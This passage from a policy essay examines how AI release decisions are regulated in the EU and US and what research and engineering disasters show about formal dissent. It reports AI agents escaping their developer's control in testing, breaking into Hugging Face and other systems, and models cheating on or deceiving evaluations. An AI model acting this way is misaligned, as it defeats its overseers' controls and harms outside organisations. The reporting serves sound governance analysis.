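The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from sending only favourable ones, but five samples can miss a problem. If a model cheated in 20 per cent of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one example in five samples would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If it cheated in 1 per cent of runs, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer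 must also hand over any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but only the developer knows which transcripts those are.

The AI Office receives the developer's report too late to decide whether a model can be released. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its justification for the release. For a model released on Monday 1 March 2027, officials might not see the detailed test results until 22 March. The public gets at most a summary of the report. The Commission can still ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after release, when people are already using it.

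### Conditions that would undo the justification

The Model Report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For M, the hypothetical model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer could write that the justification fails if someone publishes a reliable way to bypass the filters, or if customers connect M to automated laboratory equipment.

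The developer must update the report within a reasonable time if one of these things happens, if there is a serious incident or near miss, or if better test methods suggest that its assessment was materially wrong. If the developer itself plans to change the model, for instance by giving it new tools, it must finish any update to the report that the change requires before customers get the new version.

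Requiring a developer to write down in advance what would change its mind is useful because it makes such an event harder to explain away later. But the developer can write conditions so vague that no one can tell when they occur, such as "if the safeguards become significantly less effective". The requirement also concerns what might go wrong later, whereas a safety argument may already contain a mistake on the day of release. The developer has to disclose the uncertainties it knows about, but it doesn't have to identify the strongest reason to think its conclusion is already false.

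The code requires developers to look for evidence that a model is unsafe. They must try to draw out its abilities at least as well as criminals who might misuse it could, attack their own safeguards, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. None of the American rules is as demanding about how developers search for such evidence.

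The code is less specific about who looks for evidence against approval. A company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility by creating four roles. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. An executive with no responsibility for research or products supports and monitors this work, including the assessment of risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the process is adequate.

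The third role makes the assessment somewhat independent of the people who want to launch the model. The executive in this role could insist on presenting the case against a release, but the code does not require this or give the executive a veto. The code mentions openly challenging decisions only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

### When outsiders must test a model in Europe

Signatories to the code must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer must not control their conclusions. This clearly rules out a subsidiary. The code sets no limit on fees, so it is unclear whether a small security firm that gets a third of its income from one developer would qualify.

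Evaluators must also have enough access, information, computing power and time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Apollo had three days with Astra, which suggests that OpenAI's practice was well short of what the experts had in mind. It doesn't prove a breach, because 20 days is only an example and other outsiders also tested the model. A developer has to tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave evaluators, or have the evaluators report this directly, so an evaluator in Apollo's position could tell the regulator how little time it had.

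One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside testing if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable for a risk that few people know how to test. It would be a poor excuse for a large developer that already works with METR or SecureBio, unless those evaluators were all too busy.

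The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the developer has already accepted. The newer model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not pose materially different dangers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this clause as "pretty broad ranging". The speaker gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once and shows that the largest is safe.

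It makes sense not to repeat every test on a weaker related model. But the developer may also disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies for the exception can apparently serve as the reference for the next one once it has had its own risk assessment, so small increases could add up to a large one without any new outside testing. The exception shouldn't apply to a model like Astra, whose abilities were far above those of its predecessor.

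Critics have a stronger position after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, to that version's chain of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had no such guarantee when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

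### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, SB 315. It closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of SB 315's provisions take effect in 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028.

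The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how little the shared regulatory approach restricts the decision to release a model. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. They can choose who does the review and which results would stop a launch.

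A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so its voluntary promises become legal duties. It can still drop a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would therefore have allowed Anthropic to abandon its unconditional commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026. One framework can also serve several governments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), for example, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53.

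When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. An ordinary system card can contain all this. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law doesn't require the developer to report whether any employee or adviser objected, or what the strongest argument against release was.

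The ban on false statements may do more to bring out evidence against approval. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If its red team found a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model, but the system card claimed that no such method was known, the developer could have violated the ban. But the ban excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that never looked for the weakness might therefore face less legal risk than one that found it and kept quiet, at least if its failure to look was reasonable.

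California legislators have also proposed ways to organise outside checks. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and giving participating developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill required developers to have a certificate before releasing a frontier model.

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

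The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois law requires an audit of the developer's compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports, so an auditor can do the job without testing a model. Summaries can make this duty sound broader, as when DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate as long as readers understand that the auditor verifies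 compliance, and that a company can fully follow a weak framework.

To keep the audit independent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the law makes public. However, the developer chooses the auditor and may require it to read sensitive material on the premises without taking notes.

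The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, covering how it has appointed and empowered the senior people responsible for them. This could be the most valuable part, because outsiders can't judge from a published policy how much power those people have in practice. For example, an auditor might find that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no practical way to refuse the chief executive.

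An audit may also address whether a safety conclusion was sound. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that contains these duties, including its ban on misleading statements about risk. If an auditor compares the red team's records with the system card and finds a serious contradiction, the auditor should report it. A less ambitious auditor might only confirm that both documents exist. Nobody will know which approach auditors take until 2028 at the earliest.

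The audit is annual and doesn't delay a release, so a model launched just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. $3 million is less than 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

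The closest thing to a licence in the Illinois law is a disclosure statement. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement with the state's emergency management agency and paid a fee. The filing is separate from any finding that a model is safe.

### Federal review and the White House accord

The federal government came closest to controlling releases in the summer of 2026, when an export directive suspended access to Fable 5 and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request. The June executive order behind the testing programme focuses on models with strong cyber abilities, so a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon might get less attention.

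That review also gives no one a clear duty to present evidence against release. Officials can look for it when they have a model, but a developer that wants quick clearance has good reason to emphasise its safeguards. An outsider can't easily tell whether officials cleared a model because they examined and accepted the safety argument, or only because they had no further reason to ask for a delay.

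By September the White House seemed to be moving the other way. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which the president called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

1. Controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to stop it from hacking or otherwise getting unintended access to computer systems.
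2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the staff and the auditors.

The last layer could improve on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which doesn't automatically send critical findings to directors. Under the accord, directors should hear from the outside evaluator as well as from management. A director who learned that monitoring had failed would have reason to question the next release.

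The accord doesn't mention release decisions or require the outside assessment to finish before a model is released. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but not whether those controls are sufficient. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they have no common auditor or testing method. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord.

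The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration prefers for now to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A signatory that launched a model without any outside assessment would break a public promise but no new law.

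### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

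The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

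Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The count comes from OpenAI, which told the state that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. Some of these incidents may not have been cyberattacks. The complaint alleges other serious cases, including one in June in which models got non-public data from Australian government websites, and others in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

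The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it gained unfairly. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than these penalties.

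OpenAI replied that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. Other developers' models have also broken out of tests, which helps OpenAI argue that the problem is difficult but doesn't settle whether the company took reasonable precautions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

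Neither claim rests directly on SB 53, possibly because of how these laws define an incident. The Illinois law, which closely follows California's definitions, treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify, so an older, more general law may have been easier to use.

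California's suit against OpenAI is mainly about how the company developed and tested models, and press accounts don't identify a public release that it should have refused. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the suit's complaint about "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". If the state wins on that point, developers may decide that someone senior has to approve a dangerous test, just as someone approves a launch. The claim about misleading statements could affect releases more directly, because the system cards published with them contain many statements about safety.

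The word "known" also makes internal warnings important. Two employees reportedly told executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in, and their warnings could help the state show that OpenAI understood the danger. Expecting this kind of lawsuit gives a company a reason to answer objections properly, but may also tempt it to discourage employees from writing them down.

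## Whether assigned objectors improve decisions

None of these laws requires a company to appoint anyone to argue against a release. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587, the "devil's advocate", to find everything that counted against a proposed saint, such as signs that the miracles were fraudulent. It dropped the post in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). When the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud.

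Researchers have spent decades comparing people who object because it is their job, as the devil's advocate did, with people who believe their objections, as Hitchens did. Their results matter to any AI company thinking of appointing a named challenger, a person whose duty is to present the strongest case against approval.

### Structured disagreement and consensus

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, 1986) reports one of the best-known experiments. Small groups of business students worked on a case about a company's strategy, each using one of three assigned procedures. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposes a plan and the other half attacks it until both can accept a revised version. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In the consensus procedure,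 everyone talks freely until they agree.

Judges rated the recommendations of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their groups' decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, made the same comparison with fast-advancing middle managers. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry again made better decisions than consensus groups but accepted them less readily. This time there was no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Practice also improved the decisions, shortened the meetings and made people react more favourably,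 so a company that drops assigned objectors after one slow, unpleasant attempt may be giving up too early.

One explanation is that groups seeking consensus fail to use some of what their members know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that argued did significantly better than that average, while groups that sought consensus did not.

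Other researchers got less clear results. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, using 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in plant and research than the others, but devil's advocacy had no such effect. Participants also preferred dialectical inquiry to consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result. However, only two groups of managers used each procedure, and spending more on research isn't necessarily a better decision.

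Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis of the early experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found devil's advocacy more effective than an expert's recommendation alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. That comparison is relevant to AI companies because their executives usually approve a release after a recommendation from expert staff. Fjermestad's later review of 52 studies, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), also concluded that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, although case studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry.

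### When the objector is only playing a part

These experiments compare assigned disagreement with consensus. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley who had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years, wanted to know how assigned disagreement compares with sincere disagreement.

Spirituality & Health describes her group's first experiment. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages each person read from the other three were prewritten. In some sessions, one of the three appeared to argue for a much larger sum, and participants believed either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it.

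The arguments were identical, but people who thought the dissent was sincere had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who thought they were reading a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, then each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate actually believed the assigned position, but even this made no difference. Only unrequested dissent led people to think of more and better solutions.

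This counts against naming a challenger, because colleagues may discount an objection once they know someone has to make it. But the "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice typing from the script. Nemeth and her colleagues therefore measured how people respond to an argument they believe is sincere, not whether sincere people find better arguments or whether the groups made correct decisions.

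Assigned objectors may be good at finding evidence even if they are poor at opening people's minds. These experiments could not test this because the researchers supplied every argument in advance. This limit matters a great deal for AI releases. If an objector discovers that staff tested a filter on its own training data, the result is unreliable even if colleagues find the objector tiresome.

### Disagreement that already exists

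*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three people initially preferred the same option, while in others they really disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether each group sought mainly information that supported its favourite option.

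Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than a devil's advocate did. Confidence helped to explain the result, presumably because people who feel sure of an answer see less reason to look for evidence against it. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the search for evidence against approval, and its participants worked in organisations. It suggests that a company should make sure a group includes people who really disagree before it considers assigning someone to object.

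A company may do best with both real disagreement and an assigned objector. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds. Groups often keep putting money into a losing option, but this tendency was weaker in groups that disagreed from the start and also had a devil's advocate. The formal role may give people who already have doubts permission to keep expressing them.

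*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) studied teams whose members each had a different clue and had to combine them to identify the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely. The evidence about GPT-6 Astra was similarly divided among outside testers. A devil's advocate who had discovered none of their findings could still ask what the findings showed together.

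The same teams also had more personal conflict, and Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams that already welcome criticism. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to combine. These three experiments broadly support Nemeth's preference for real dissent, but they don't replicate her results because none repeated her design exactly.

### Students, managers and chief executives

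Release decisions differ from those in nearly all of this research in who makes them. Most experimental groups consist of students who decide together, and Fjermestad points out that the experiments leave out leadership. At OpenAI, the chief executive can ignore the advisers, so a challenger who persuades most of them, which would be enough to win the argument in an experiment, may still not change the decision.

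In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three more powerful "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI system regularly raised its own counterarguments, which improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another, the junior could also send the system private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

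The experiment measured how people felt, not whether they decided well. It still gives a company reason not to assume that an anonymous channel will make employees comfortable objecting. A junior employee whose objection appears under another name also can't defend it openly when colleagues dismiss it.

An experimental group also usually has a short case, no product to sell and no reason to punish its critic. This probably makes devil's advocacy look easier than it would be in a company. Chanin and Simko doubted that anyone in a real company would be willing to argue the complete opposite of a plan. But the critics in these experiments could use only the material they were given, while a challenger inside an AI company could spend weeks on the problem and run new tests. The experiments may therefore also underestimate what the role can achieve.

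Research on working teams is only mildly encouraging. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disagreement in hospitals, reports that meta-analyses find only a weak overall link between disagreement about a task and team performance. The link is stronger for senior teams, when performance is measured by the quality of a particular decision, and when the disagreement does not turn personal. Executives deciding on a release meet the first two conditions, but the third depends on how they treat the person who objects.

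### Challenger and the burden of proof

Evidence from other industries is less controlled than an experiment, but it includes decisions by experts with a great deal at stake. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The next morning was expected to be unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers feared that this would stiffen the O-rings, rubber seals in the rockets' joints, and let hot gas escape. They recommended in writing against launching Challenger below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight.

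NASA officials challenged the recommendation and asked for more data. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his colleagues in Utah asked for about five minutes to confer and took half an hour. During the break, a senior manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the group came back, they said the evidence about temperature was "inconclusive" and they therefore recommended a launch.

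The "inconclusive" evidence allowed the launch to go ahead only because the engineers were expected to prove that it was unsafe. If launching had required good evidence of safety, the same evidence would have meant waiting. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof, and that he and his colleagues could not meet the new one. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

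Better evidence was available. On the earlier flights with joints at 66 degrees or warmer, O-rings had suffered heat damage on three out of 20. On the flights at 63 degrees or colder, they had suffered it on four out of four. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

That is about one in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing a dividing line afterwards can choose a convenient one. But the engineers, who had a few hours to prepare, concentrated on flights with damage and left out most of the undamaged ones, which hid the pattern. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that Thiokol's engineers had discussed problems with the joints for years. Someone with a standing duty to argue against launching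 might therefore have compared the damaged and undamaged flights months earlier.

The objection also did not reach the people who made the final decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they did not know about the written recommendation, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had reversed their position. It thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. McDonald's refusal to sign the new recommendation was a weak check because another Thiokol manager could sign it instead, and did.

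AI developers rarely have a variable as clear as temperature or a record of 24 flights of nearly the same machine. A critic of a release will therefore often have only inconclusive evidence, and the burden of proof will matter more. OpenAI's practice of treating a model as dangerous when it can't rule out a dangerous capability rightly puts that burden on those who say the model is safe. The same rule would have to apply to safeguards, or staff who doubt a filter could be asked to prove that it fails, as Boisjoly was asked to prove that the launch was unsafe.

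### NASA's dissent procedure and the launch of 2006

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Investigators found that engineers who were worried about the damage again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. NASA has since given engineering and safety officials funding and lines of authority separate from those of the project managers whose work they review.

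NPR 7120.5, NASA's rules for managing space flight projects, gives anyone involved in a decision three choices: to agree, to disagree but support the decision, or to dissent formally. A formal dissent works as follows:

1. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons, and what each side recommends.
2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
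3. The manager makes a decision and puts the reasons in the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, if necessary all the way to the head of the agency.

The joint document is a good idea because each side will notice if the other describes its argument unfairly. In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it down afterwards.

About 20 officials voted at NASA's June 2006 readiness review for Discovery's flight STS-121, Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, voted against launching because they were worried about 37 pieces of foam on the fuel tank called ice-frost ramps. A joint propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres also considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

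The engineers thought no piece of foam heavier than 0.2 pounds would break off, but Spaceflight Now reported that they could not prove it. When NASA tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, a large chunk of it blew off, while the old design lost only a little foam in the same conditions. O'Connor and Scolese still wanted a redesign before the flight, as they explained in a statement released by NASA (2006).

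Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them. In remarks collected in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he said he did not see foam as a threat to the crew. He reasoned that even if it damaged Discovery on the way up, the astronauts would reach orbit and could repair the shuttle or shelter in the space station. He also wanted to finish the station.

The objectors accepted this reasoning about the crew. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) describes their handwritten notes on the Certificate of Flight Readiness, in which they explained that they did not oppose Griffin's decision to proceed. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that both men relied on the station as a refuge and on NASA's ability to send a rescue flight. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

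The shuttle's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because even if the chance of losing it had been as high as one in 50, it would still have come back 98 per cent of the time. But NASA handled the disagreement well. Griffin knew exactly what he was overruling, the objectors put their reasons on the document that authorised the launch, and all three explained themselves to the press before the launch. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of its advisers objected to releasing Astra.

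O'Connor and Scolese had unusual advantages, because they were too senior to ignore and Griffin had no investors waiting for a product. Formal dissent is also limited, at AI companies too, because an appeal ends with the head of the organisation, who may have made the original decision. The astronauts knew about the foam and had agreed to fly. A developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't ask everyone the model might harm for their consent.

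### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has one procedure for objecting to a document before anyone signs it and another for challenging a position the agency has already adopted.

The non-concurrence process is for documents that are still in draft. NRC staff who work on a document normally have to concur, or formally agree, before a manager issues it. An employee who disagrees can do the following:

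1. Refuse to concur, and explain on a standard form what is wrong and how to fix it.
2. Discuss the objection with the managers responsible, who may change the document.
3. Receive a written response on the same form before the manager signs.

The manager can still issue the document unchanged. But the form becomes part of the official record, and the employee can ask the agency to make it public.

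The Differing Professional Opinion programme is slower and more formal:

1. An employee submits a written opinion that describes the agency's position, why it is wrong, and what could happen as a result.
2. The programme's manager checks that the submission qualifies and sends it to a senior official.
3. That official appoints a review panel, usually of three people, one of them chosen from names that the employee suggests.
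4. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the concerns, investigates them and reports.
5. The official decides and explains the decision in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this programme in July 2013. He argued that new information about nearby faults meant the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand stronger shaking. A panel examined his argument and disagreed, as did the official who received its report. The agency rejected his appeal in September 2014 and published the file.

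Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision. OpenAI's Compliance team does not have to give such an answer to an employee with a safety concern. But Peck's answer took 14 months, and the plant kept operating throughout. In the 14 months before December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released several generations of models. An AI company could copy the non-concurrence process with few changes, but a review as slow as Peck's would usually end after customers had moved to a newer model.

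Staff can also be afraid to use good procedures. In 2018 the NRC published a study of reprisal and its chilling effect on staff who raise concerns, and some people who had used these procedures believed they had suffered for it. NRC staff are civil servants, and the law protects them better than it protects most employees of American technology companies. If an AI company receives few formal objections, its staff may therefore be satisfied, or they may be afraid to object.

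An NRC employee who objects is challenging the judgement of a regulator, which neither owns the plant nor profits from it, whereas an AI company's employee is challenging a decision that the company's revenue may depend on.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan shortly after it refuelled in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a compartment beside one of the tanks. The people who wrote the aircraft's recently completed safety case were supposed to find dangers like this one.

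*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, explained how the people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete.

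BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and about 30 per cent "unclassified". For many, it gave only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company's representatives did not disclose these figures when they presented the work to the ministry as finished. The project team had given much of the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. The team later dealt with the open hazards on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate.

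QinetiQ should have caught this. It was a separate company from BAE Systems, had the technical expertise, and gave its advice before the ministry accepted the work. But it sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting at which the ministry considered BAE Systems' reports, and then endorsed the work without having read the reports or otherwise checked them. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

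QinetiQ had no duty to raise objections, so its silence looked like approval. An AI company could satisfy every rule about reviewer independence and get the same result. If the ministry had required QinetiQ to name the three most serious open hazards and explain why each was tolerable, somebody would have had to read the reports. Haddon-Cave's recommendations included renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter, so that people would think about what could go wrong.

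The comparison with AI isn't exact. An inspector could have looked into the compartment and seen a hot pipe near a possible source of fuel, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights in the same way. Developers also don't have 30 years of service to make them complacent, though they can become complacent much faster. METR reasonably took some comfort from Claude Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use, but such a record would become a bad reason for approval if executives began to assume each new model was safe because its predecessor had caused no disaster.

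### What objectors had and lacked

The objectors in these cases had very different positions, and formal independence does not separate the useful ones from the useless.

| Objector | Access to evidence | Independence | Timing | Required answer | Power to stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Good, but with hours to analyse it | Little; they worked for NASA's contractor | The night before launch | No | No |
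| O'Connor and Scolese, 2006 | Full | Separate from the project's managers | Two weeks before launch | Griffin gave one publicly | No |
| NRC employee who refuses to concur | The draft and the work behind it | A colleague of the authors | Before the document is signed | Yes, in writing | No |
| Michael Peck, 2013 | An inspector's knowledge of the plant | A panel reviewed his case | After the agency had taken its position | Yes, in writing, with an appeal | No |
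| QinetiQ, the Nimrod's adviser | Available but not used | A separate company | Before acceptance | No | It could refuse to endorse the work |

QinetiQ had the strongest formal position in the table but contributed the least. Thiokol's engineers correctly identified the danger despite having almost no independence. Access and expertise seem to matter more for finding a problem, while independence matters more for pressing the objection when a manager resists. An AI company that can't find an outsider who knows its systems well enough could therefore use an insider, provided that the launch team's managers don't control that person's pay and career.

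The effect of answering an objection depends on when the answer comes. The NRC's non-concurrence process requires an answer while the authors can still change the document. Anthropic's directors normally see the staff's criticisms after approval, when an answer may only explain the decision. If an objection arrives the night before a launch, there is no time to gather better evidence, and every hour of discussion looks like a delay.

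None of the objectors could stop a decision alone, except perhaps QinetiQ, the ministry's adviser, which might have held up acceptance by refusing its endorsement. These cases don't show that a challenger needs a veto. QinetiQ had something close to one and did not use it, and O'Connor and Scolese might have hesitated to vote no if their votes alone would have grounded the shuttle. Someone who can't block a release is free to report every serious doubt, because someone else will decide how much it matters. But the objection may then change nothing, as happened in 2006. Thiokol's engineers had no rule requiring that their written objection reach the people deciding on the launch, and such a rule might have been enough without a veto.

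## Proposals for named challengers and recorded objections

The Nimrod inquiry wanted to turn safety cases into "risk cases". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers keep writing safety cases and that someone else write a risk case against each one.

### Putting a model on trial

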